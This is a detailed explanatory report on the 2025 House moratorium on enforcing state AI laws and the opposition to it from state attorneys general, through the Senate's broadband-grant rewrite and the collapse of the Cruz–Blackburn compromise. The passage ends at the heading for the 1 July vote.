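# State attorneys general against the 2025 congressional moratorium on state AI laws

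## What the House moratorium would have stopped states from doing

In May 2025 Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a clause to their budget bill that would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. Many states had passed AI laws but Congress had passed no general one, so the clause would have suspended the state laws without putting a federal law in their place. Forty state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to remove the clause, and the Senate did so on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried to revive the moratorium that November by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general again opposed it.

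### Attorneys general, preemption and the budget bill

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. The office defends the state's laws in court and enforces many of them, including consumer protection law, under which it can investigate and sue companies. Much of that work relies on the state's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies to car dealers and software companies alike. Lawyers call such a statute a generally applicable law, which treats AI like any other product or conduct. Attorneys general of both parties send joint letters through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG).

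State attorneys general have long worried about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. *The Law of Preemption* (2020), NAAG's manual for lawyers who fight such cases for the states, says that "few legal doctrines are more important to state Attorneys General". When Congress preempts a state statute, the attorney general loses the power to sue under it. The doctrine comes from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which places federal law above state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly, in the text of a statute, or by implication, through the statute's structure and purpose. The House clause would have preempted state law expressly.

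The moratorium was placed in H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill, because H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and H.R. 1 eventually passed the Senate by 51 to 50. Under the Byrd rule, however, senators can strike provisions from a reconciliation bill that have no real bearing on the budget. This helps to explain why the section containing the moratorium also gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, on the argument this pairing seemed to prepare for, that the government cannot modernise efficiently if divergent state laws slow the spread of the products it wants to buy.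 Zweifel-Keegan expected critics to find the link contrived.

### The ban and its definitions

The ban is a single sentence in section 43201. The House version would have barred states and their political subdivisions from enforcing, for ten years from enactment, any of their laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce" (AGORA, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201*, 2025).

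The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws. Legislatures could still have passed such laws, and existing ones would have stayed on the books, but no attorney general could have acted on them. Since H.R. 1 became law on 4 July 2025, the ban would have lasted until July 2035. It would also have applied to each "political subdivision" of a state, a term that includes cities, counties and smaller bodies. *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) collects comments from eight specialists. One of them, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought that, at face value, the ban would stop a local school board from forbidding pupils to draft their papers with a chatbot. The ban covered only a state's own laws, so attorneys general could still have sued under federal statutes that give them that power.

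The drafters took their definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 statute, which describes a machine-based system that, for objectives humans set, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. They defined an AI model as a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, and an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. The broadest term, "automated decision system", covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or other simplified output "to materially influence or replace human decision making". An old regression formula that produces credit scores fits that description. Steve Elkins, a Minnesota legislator, told the IAPP that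 the moratorium would probably block parts of the privacy law he wrote because they govern profiling, although they never mention artificial intelligence.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who favoured the moratorium, conceded in Hendrix's collection that its definition of AI might cover advanced spreadsheets. He thought this harmless because a court would only need to decide whether a state law singles out AI. But the moratorium's text did not mention singling out AI. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that a law can regulate something without targeting it, as speed limits do with cars, trucks and bicycles.

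### The exemptions

The House text exempted state law on four grounds:

- **Easing the use of AI.** The law's primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help its deployment, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that people adopt AI faster.
- **No special requirement.** The law puts no substantive requirement on AI, whether on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax or anything else. A requirement may stand if federal law imposes it, or if a generally applicable law imposes it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with "comparable functions".
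- **Fair fees.** Any fee or bond is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems.
- **Criminal penalties.** A provision stays enforceable to the extent that breaking it carries a criminal penalty.

The word "and" put the protection for general laws in doubt. It joins the first three items, so on a literal reading a law has to satisfy all three. Venzke concluded that civil rights, privacy and tort law would fail the first test, because they treat AI like everything else but no legislature passed them to ease its adoption. Supporters rejected this reading, and one representative told critics to read the bill. The drafters probably meant the exemptions as alternatives. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a long set of answers from two advocates of the idea, lists them that way, and *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) interprets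 a later Senate version the same way. But the House wording did not support that interpretation, and House Republicans kept the "and" when they revised the passage between committee and floor.

A court might have held that the moratorium did not preempt general laws by applying the presumption against preemption, under which judges are reluctant to find that Congress displaced the states' traditional powers. Frazier and Thierer raise that possibility, but note that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when Congress preempts expressly.

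The term "comparable functions" was also ambiguous. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports observed that states tend to legislate about things only AI can do, such as making realistic deepfakes or automatically screening thousands of job applicants. Where no comparable non-AI system exists, a judge could find that the condition has no effect or that it is impossible to meet. Months later, in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) still found very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in this setting. His example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids using any technology to copy an artist's voice, though legislators plainly passed it because of AI.

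The moratorium appears to have banned even a kind of law that Frazier and Thierer recommend to states. They suggest that a state worried about biased lending algorithms should strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems used in lending, without naming AI. But automated decision systems were also a protected category, and the exemption required a law to treat systems outside the protected categories the same way.

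Because the moratorium exempted criminal laws, a state could still have prosecuted someone under an AI-specific criminal statute, but it would have lost the power to bring a civil suit under an AI-specific consumer law. Legislatures could also have used the exemption to keep an AI rule in force by making its breach a crime.

### One chatbot under two laws

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that gives financial advice without revealing that it is a machine, in a state that requires disclosure. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, for example, requires disclosure in certain settings, including regulated occupations, and creates civil liability for consumer protection violations that involve AI.

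The moratorium would almost certainly have stopped the state from enforcing such a statute. The chatbot is an AI system sold across state lines, and the duty to disclose restricts how the company may run it, applies only to AI, and does nothing to make AI easier to adopt. The disclosure rule would have survived only if it carried a criminal penalty. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a law-by-law analysis for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rated the Utah act "likely" to become void. Haykel's group criticised the moratorium, but Chilson's test, whether a law singles out AI, gives the same answer.

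Supporters of the moratorium insisted that if a chatbot told a customer it was a licensed human adviser, the attorney general could still sue under the state's general ban on deceptive practices. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed unfair and deceptive practices law among the remedies attorneys general would keep. A false claim to be human deceives the customer whether it comes from a chatbot or a scripted telephone line, so the state would be treating the two alike. The company's lawyers could still have argued that a suit over a chatbot's statements "otherwise regulates" an AI system, and that a deceptive-practices statute fails the literal three-part test because its purpose is not to promote AI. The state would have replied that a general ban on deception does not regulate AI and so needs no exemption. The state had the stronger argument, but it might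 have needed years in court to establish it.

The general law would have survived, but it would not have fully replaced the disclosure law. A company violates a disclosure statute just by failing to disclose, whereas under a general ban on deception the attorney general has to show that the silence misled people, which is harder if the chatbot made no false claim. Kirk Cullimore, the Republican state senator who sponsored the Utah act, said that deceptive practices were already illegal and that his bill clarified liability when AI is involved, a clarification Utah would have lost under the moratorium.

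It was unclear whether the moratorium would have blocked state privacy laws. Haykel thought it might void the Texas privacy act, because the act lets people opt out of solely automated profiling. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told The Markup (2025) that one could reasonably read the exemptions to spare state privacy laws, but that counting on courts to agree would be risky.

### A ban with no federal rule behind it

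Preemption usually comes with a replacement. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the idea that Congress should override state laws "with national-level standards", and federal approval rules for medical devices work this way. Section 43201 contained no standard for AI companies to meet, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal statute that set up broad authority over the development or use of AI. Congress could have written a standard at any time during the ten years, but the clause did not require it to do so or end the ban early if it did. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the clause's main defenders, said "No one wants this to go on for ten years" and wanted Congress to pass a full framework.

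Frazier and Thierer answer that Congress has blocked state laws before without replacing them with federal rules. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred state rules that kept firms out of the telephone market, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. Both acts are precedents, but they were narrower than the moratorium. Telecommunications already had a federal regulator, and the 1998 act concerned taxes, whereas the moratorium reached rules on safety, data and civil liability.

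### The case for the moratorium

Supporters of the moratorium objected mainly to the volume of state AI legislation. At a hearing on 21 May 2025, Obernolte said that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of the year and called the number "very alarming". NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned of "an avalanche of regulation". If each state wrote its own rules, a company selling nationally would have to track and obey up to 50 sets of them, and the strictest states could end up setting terms for the rest. Thierer's written evidence, *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, described American developers as caught between a "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of mandates from California and other states.

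Supporters also argued that the cost would burden small firms most, because they have less revenue to cover legal work. Frazier and Thierer point to bills in New York and Illinois that would each have required AI developers to file a different kind of report and submit to outside audits. Claims Journal's *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google had also argued that state rules would hold the technology back, and that Meta had told the White House in April that such rules would raise compliance costs.

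Supporters of a moratorium cited competition with China as a reason for urgency. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the 21 May hearing, said that heavy-handed regulation might kill the next great American company and that China was close behind. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America’s AI Opportunity* records a witness's estimate that many Chinese models were 85 to 90 per cent of the way to the best American ones. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, also backed a moratorium, although he had signed a broad state AI law a year earlier. His spokesman said he would prefer one lasting two to four years.

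Even Haykel granted that a single national rule would spare start-ups high compliance costs. But the figure of 1,000 counts bills introduced, most of which die. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* counted 99 that became law in 2024 and 61 by mid-May 2025. Brookman added that many of those laws cover narrow subjects such as self-driving cars or mental health chatbots, so a given developer may face few of them. The New York bill targeted the most advanced models, which few small firms build. A Chinese company selling in Texas would have to obey Texas law too. The case for uniformity was also, strictly, a case for one federal rule. When Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a ten-year "learning period" for the states, Altman said he was unsure what that meant but liked the sound of "one federal approach".

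### From committee to the House floor

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on Sunday 11 May 2025. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported that week, in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*, that the clause had surprised people who follow the industry and outraged state governments. The committee took up the text two days later in an overnight session. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, moved to delete the moratorium, which he called an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech" (Privacy Daily, 2025). His amendment failed by 24 votes to 29, and the committee then advanced the communications part of the bill by 29 to 24.

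After the House Budget Committee voted down the whole reconciliation bill on 16 May, Republican leaders revived it and made two main changes to the moratorium before the floor vote. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), the draft of 11 May, had covered any law "regulating" AI. The final House text added a reference to interstate commerce and an exemption for criminal penalties.

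The House passed H.R. 1 on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars, Final*. The moratorium was one subsection of this tax and spending bill, so the House tally is a poor measure of support for the ban, and the committee's vote on Pallone's amendment is a better one.

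## The letter of 40 attorneys general, May 2025

Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress on 16 May 2025, three days after the Energy and Commerce Committee took up the moratorium and six days before the House passed it. They asked the leaders of both parties in both chambers to remove the moratorium from the bill. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, notes that this was an official policy letter of the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG).

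### Who signed

Democrats Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont led the letter with Republicans John Formella of New Hampshire and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) lists signers from 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs* instead put the coalition at 37, which is the number of states alone. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts* (2025) gave 39, apparently leaving out Raoul.

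All 22 Democratic state attorneys general signed. The Republicans split almost evenly, with 15 signing (Arkansas, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah and Virginia) and 13 not signing (Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Kentucky, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Texas, West Virginia and Wyoming). None of the 13 is known to have given a reason. A missing signature is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because an attorney general could have disliked the clause and still not wanted to criticise the president's main bill.

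The offices shared most of the text of their press releases, so differences between the parties show up mainly in the personal statements. Skrmetti said that state and federal efforts together had been "at best, barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech", and he expected technology companies to violate privacy, consumer protection and antitrust law repeatedly if state oversight ended. Clark, in Vermont Business Magazine's *AG Clark leads bipartisan letter to Congress opposing amendment*, wanted to protect elections, data privacy and people targeted by scams. Anthony Brown gave the same three concerns in the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Joins Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025). Kris Mayes went furthest from consumer protection, mentioning displaced workers and AI's use of scarce water in the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General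 Mayes Joins Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment*. Skrmetti's statement cannot represent all 15 Republicans, but he and the Democrats both raised privacy and consumer protection, which are the laws their offices enforce.

### The case they put to Congress

The attorneys general began by saying that states had legislated because Congress had not. They said that state legislatures had become the usual place to deal with AI's risks, and that most of the resulting laws relied on attorneys general for enforcement. Legislators had worked on these laws for years with consumers, companies and advocates, they said, and AI would keep creating problems nobody could yet foresee.

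The attorneys general warned that the moratorium would affect "hundreds of existing and pending state laws" in both Republican-led and Democratic-led states. The figure is plausible, but it includes many bills that would never pass, as does the count of 1,000 used by the moratorium's supporters.

Third, they objected that Congress offered nothing in place of the state laws. StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium* quotes their claim that the bill would leave Americans "entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI". They thought it irresponsible for Congress to stop the states from acting while failing to act itself.

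The attorneys general cited data privacy and social media as evidence that waiting for Congress does harm. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, and states had written their own. If Congress moved as slowly on AI, the moratorium could run for most of its ten years with no federal standard in place.

Obernolte drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He blamed the failure of a federal privacy law on state legislators' attachment to their own laws, saying in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* that they "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks". His view has some support, since attorneys general resisted preemption in the federal privacy bills of 2022 and 2024, as Kelley Drye points out. But a moratorium would also have weakened one of the main pressures on Congress. Companies ask for a federal law largely to escape differing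 state laws, and would have had less reason to ask once those laws were suspended.

Congress did act on one of the harms the attorneys general had listed. On 19 May, three days after the letter, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove sexually explicit images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The act did not address most of the other harms.

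The attorneys general conceded that AI raises national security questions that belong to the federal government, and that the United States should lead the world in the technology. They denied that suspending state law was a sensible way to achieve that lead, and offered to work with Congress on a federal framework.

### The framework they had proposed in 2023

The attorneys general already had a framework they could cite. In June 2023, a bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general had answered a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. *Attorney General Miyares Urges Transparent, Risk-based Approach to AI Governance* (Stuart, 2023) reports that Jason Miyares, the Republican attorney general of Virginia, was among the group's leaders. Miyares wanted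 a legal framework in place early so that developers would research and vet the technology thoroughly.

The group recommended that the government concentrate on high-risk uses of AI rather than regulate every system alike. Developers of high-risk systems would have to test and assess them reliably and be open about how they work, with government oversight. The attorneys general also asked for concurrent enforcement, which would let both them and federal agencies enforce the same federal law. They justified their role by calling themselves "trusted intermediaries" for consumers.

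Concurrent enforcement would address much of the complaint about 50 sets of rules, because a company would face the same federal rule in every state. But one attorney general might still interpret that rule more strictly than another. Concurrent enforcement also leaves open whether a state could add stronger rules, which the attorneys general later disagreed about.

### Their examples against the House text

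The attorneys general listed kinds of state law that the moratorium would endanger. They were responding to the committee's draft, which did not yet exempt criminal laws. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the House Rules Committee added that exemption later. An Energy and Commerce Committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the late changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would help states enforce laws against child sexual abuse material. The letter may have contributed to the changes, but the spokesperson did not credit it.

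The attorneys general were right that the moratorium threatened AI disclosure laws. KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* describes a California rule that requires health care providers to tell patients when they are communicating with an AI. The moratorium would almost certainly have blocked that rule as well as Utah's disclosure law.

**Election deepfakes.** States that treat deceptive political deepfakes as crimes could have kept prosecuting them under the House text, but many states use civil remedies instead. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, by Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, gives several examples. Arizona imposes a civil penalty on anyone who distributes a deceptive deepfake of a candidate in the 90 days before an election without disclosing that it contains AI-generated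 content. The moratorium would probably have blocked that penalty, although Arizona could have argued that it regulates campaigners rather than AI systems.

Washington and Montana instead let the candidate sue. Cantwell thought the moratorium would stop these suits too, but the text is less clear. It said that no *state* may enforce a law regulating AI, and a candidate who sues is not the state. But a law could be exempt only if it avoided certain requirements, including "civil liability", which suggests the drafters meant to suspend liability rules no matter who sues.

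On explicit deepfakes, the attorneys general cited a Colorado bill that was not yet law. Plural Policy's *Intimate Digital Depictions Criminal & Civil Actions* (2025) shows that the legislature finished the bill on 6 May and the governor signed it on 2 June. The act lets people sue anyone who discloses, or threatens to disclose, a realistic fake image of their intimate body parts. It also changes the state's criminal law, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary (2025).

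The committee's draft endangered both the act's criminal provisions and its right to sue. The House exemption would have saved the criminal provisions. Colorado could have argued that the right to sue would also survive, because the act covers images made with ordinary editing software and so treats AI like comparable tools. Cantwell expected the moratorium to block victims' suits in general, but she acknowledged that Washington's similar law might count as neutral.

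**Rent-setting algorithms.** The letter's worst citation was to a Colorado bill that would have stopped landlords from using algorithms to set rents. The bill had failed a year earlier, and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) gives its status as "Deemed Lost". A few weeks after the letter, Cantwell also wrongly listed Colorado as the first state to prohibit the practice. No state had an outright ban in May 2025. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York became the first, and Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025) dates the governor's signature to 15 October 2025.

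The underlying concern was still sound, because the moratorium applied to cities as well as states. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had banned software that recommends rents to landlords. Such software closely fits the definition of an automated decision system, so the moratorium would probably have blocked these bans. An attorney general could still have used general antitrust law against landlords who fixed prices through shared software, because that law treats the software like any other means of collusion.

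The moratorium posed the smallest threat to state laws on spam calls. A telemarketing law that restricts unwanted calls, whatever technology places them, is generally applicable and would probably have survived. A state rule aimed only at AI-generated voices would have been at risk, but attorneys general could still have sued over illegal robocalls under the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

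The attorneys general also warned that the moratorium could disable parts of broader privacy laws, including the right to opt out of certain automated decisions and the duty to assess the risks of profiling. Cantwell counted 17 states with an opt-out from profiling, including Texas, Tennessee, Indiana and Nebraska. Specialists disagreed about how the moratorium would affect these provisions. Frazier and Thierer expected general privacy laws to survive and thought the moratorium endangered only rules that burden AI systems but not comparable technology. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who worked on privacy law there, told the IAPP that any attempt to include existing privacy laws would start a big legal fight, and he doubted that it would happen.

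The moratorium's text supported the attorneys general's position, because "solely automated" profiling fits the definition of an automated decision system. Haykel thought a court might limit the moratorium to laws mainly about AI, but he found that this reading conflicted with the text's plain meaning.

Congress could thus have learned from the letter which areas of state law were in danger. The letter was less reliable about which laws were in force, because the Colorado bill it cited on explicit images was unsigned and the one on rents had failed.

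### Objections to the letter

"Entirely unprotected" overstated the danger, because federal law would have stayed in force and general state laws probably would have too. Frazier and Thierer had effective evidence against the claim. In 2024 the attorney general of Massachusetts had advised companies that existing state laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". Massachusetts signed the letter a year later. Several offices went further in their press releases, warning that the moratorium would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level", which was a greater overstatement.

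This objection does not refute the narrower claim that general laws mostly let an attorney general act after someone has suffered harm, whereas many AI laws impose duties beforehand. At the House hearing on 21 May, members discussed a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge had allowed a lawsuit blaming the company to go ahead, so ordinary liability law was working to some extent. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a witness, instead concluded from the case that "[p]revention is the cure when it comes to a range of AI harms".

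Regulators may also need specific laws to get the evidence to enforce general ones. More than 140 civil rights and consumer groups told Congress that without AI transparency rules, regulators might never learn enough about a system to show that it discriminates. This is a good argument for disclosure and record-keeping rules, but a weaker one for outright bans.

In their joint letter, the attorneys general said little about the burden of differing state laws beyond stating their preference for a federal framework. Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025) summarises a 23 June letter to Senate leaders from six Democratic signers, the attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont. They called the concern overstated because states work together and build on one another's laws. Privacy law supports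 them, since 17 states adopted some form of the same opt-out. Even Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the IAPP that the patchwork of state privacy laws was "not ideal" but had become "manageable". However, he doubted that AI laws would converge in the same way, and thought that differing state rules for the most advanced models would be very damaging. Nobody could settle that question in 2025, because few states had broad AI laws to compare.

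The attorneys general also had their own interest in opposing the moratorium, which would have reduced their offices' power. They had opposed preemption before, and the federal framework they preferred gave them a role in enforcing it. This interest helps to explain why 15 Republicans opposed a Republican bill, but it does not fully account for the attorneys general's record. Some of them objected to the federal privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 because the bills displaced stronger state laws, even though state attorneys general would have been able to enforce the new rules. Their interest also does not show how a court would have interpreted section 43201.

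### Weiser's separate letter

Weiser, one of the four leaders, also wrote to Congress alone, and he was willing to give up much more state power than his colleagues had offered. His letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, dates from late November 2025, though it is undated and easy to mistake for a companion to the May letter. In it, he refers to a speech he gave on 30 September 2025 and to a draft executive order that threatened Colorado's federal funds. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports that the draft was circulating when attorneys general wrote to Congress again in November. Weiser also describes his letter as a supplement to a joint one, almost certainly the letter that the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) dates to 25 November.

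Weiser wanted Congress to set uniform federal standards that would preempt state law in most areas and that state attorneys general could enforce. He had argued for the same arrangement in data privacy since 2019. He agreed with supporters of the moratorium that state action risked "a patchwork quilt of obligations", and he cited Colorado's law against AI discrimination as an example. The law, he wrote, put unnecessary costs on businesses that use AI for tasks such as hiring, and he had asked the legislature to revise it. Even so, he called the threat to withhold Colorado's funds unconstitutional and promised to fight it in court.

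Other opponents of the moratorium would not have accepted Weiser's bargain. Tom Kemp, who ran California's privacy agency and joined the six attorneys general in their June letter, wanted floor preemption, in which a high federal minimum displaces weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in force. Under Weiser's plan, California would usually have had to give up its stronger rules, although its attorney general could still have sued under the federal ones.

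Weiser insisted that the federal standards come before any preemption. Based on his own litigation, he feared that a broad moratorium would give companies immunity for harm they caused with AI. Colorado and other states were suing social media companies over harm to children's mental health, and the companies had invoked Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Weiser wrote that Congress had passed that law at a very different time and for very different purposes.

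## How the Senate came to remove the moratorium by 99 votes to 1

In the Senate, supporters of the moratorium first had to get it past the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of reconciliation bills. When a senator objects under the rule, the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, judges whether the objection is sound. Overriding a sound objection takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. A ban on enforcing state laws involves no spending by itself, and according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025), several senators doubted that the House text would pass.

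### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on a grant. Under the text he released on 5 June 2025, states would have to suspend their AI laws for ten years to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays states to extend internet access. Inside Global Tech (2025) puts the programme at $42.45 billion, to which the bill would add $500 million. The Byrd rule lets a reconciliation bill set the terms of federal spending, so a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could count as a budget matter if made in return for a grant.

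The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted this approach in a ruling announced on Saturday 21 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). Cruz then revised the text, and MacDonough cleared the new version on Friday 27 June. News From The States describes that version as a pause only for states that wanted a share of the $500 million.

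Sources disagreed about how much money a state could lose. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Cruz's first version would have barred states that regulate AI from the $42 billion fund, and that the revision would have barred them only from the new $500 million. Cantwell maintained that the revision still held the $42 billion "hostage", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, also thought a court would most likely find that the text applied to all the BEAD money.

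The final draft, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), supports them. It would have let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the pause, and it did not limit those funds to the new money. If the department had split the $500 million equally among 50 states, each would have received about $10 million, so a state could have risked a much larger grant to get a small one.

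A state could have avoided that risk by declining the new money. Cantwell claimed that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to take the deal or lose all their BEAD funding, but the draft itself did not require any state to accept. Democrats still wanted firmer protection for the existing grants. Communications Daily (2025) describes an amendment from Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware that would have removed any language cutting BEAD.

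The attorney general of a state that took the money would have been little better off than under the House ban, because the draft forbade the state to enforce its AI laws even if the attorney general had opposed taking the grant. Companies could probably have sued to block those laws as well. Arnold and Bullock compare the draft with the Airline Deregulation Act, whose similar wording courts have read as allowing private parties to sue to block state laws. An AI company that expected a state to sue it could have asked a federal judge to declare the state law unenforceable, or waited for the suit and used the moratorium as a defence. Arnold and Bullock considered allowing private lawsuits a second violation of the Byrd rule, because such lawsuits are not a term of a grant, and they believed MacDonough had not yet ruled on the question.

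### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of four Republican senators who openly opposed the provision from the start of the Senate debate, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She had long worked on children's online safety, and Nashville's music industry had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act against voice cloning. On Sunday 29 June, she announced a deal with Cruz. PYMNTS quotes her as saying she was pleased that he had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

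The compromise cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It kept the exemption for generally applicable laws and listed as examples laws on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse imagery, and the unauthorised use of someone's name, face or voice. The exemption also covered common law, the rules that judges have developed through cases, which includes negligence.

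The new text fixed a defect in the House version by putting "or" between the exemption for laws that ease the use of AI and the exemption for general laws. A consumer protection statute no longer had to ease the use of AI to be exempt. But the new text omitted the House exemption for criminal penalties. A state would have had to show that an AI-specific criminal law fit one of the remaining exemptions before prosecuting someone under it.

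The deal also required an exempt general law to be one that may address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes of the law". The drafters did not define an undue burden or say who had to prove one.

Critics argued that this qualification took back the exemptions Blackburn had won. In a commentary published on the evening of the deal, Arnold and Bullock pointed out that the ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, and that AI companies would bear nearly all of its cost, so a court could easily call the burden disproportionate. A comma separated the qualification from the list before it, which suggested that it governed every item and not only the last, common law. They also thought the qualification would make little sense if it applied to common law alone, because a general body of law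 was the least likely to burden AI disproportionately. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably lose their protection.

The same difficulty affected the laws that attorneys general use most. If a state had sued over a chatbot that posed as a licensed human adviser, the company could have conceded that the ban on deceptive practices was general but argued that applying it to a chatbot was unduly burdensome. The state would probably have won such an obvious case, but companies would have had a stronger argument in less obvious ones. Arnold and Bullock named facial recognition and data protection laws among those that might no longer qualify.

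Supporters of the compromise thought these fears were exaggerated. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the deal simply named particular kinds of general law that would be exempt. A state could also have argued that a burden is not "undue" if the law needs it to achieve its purpose. That argument is reasonable, but it is harder to argue that the burden is not "disproportionate" when a law was written because of AI. The critics had the better reading of the text, although some overstated it. Public Citizen, for example, said the clause would undermine "every consumer protection law passed at the state level".

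Opposition to the deal grew within a day. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* includes statements from child safety groups, unions and the Songwriters of North America, who thought any moratorium would weaken protections for creators. It also quotes the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis, who complained of a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Cantwell and Edward Markey of Massachusetts filed an amendment to delete the moratorium.

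Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the night of 30 June. Axios (2025) reported that the objections had centred on the burden clause. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces her statement, in which she thanked Cruz for his efforts but called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She also wanted Congress to pass federal laws on children's safety and online privacy before it blocked the states, which left her open to preemption in principle.

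### The vote of 1 July

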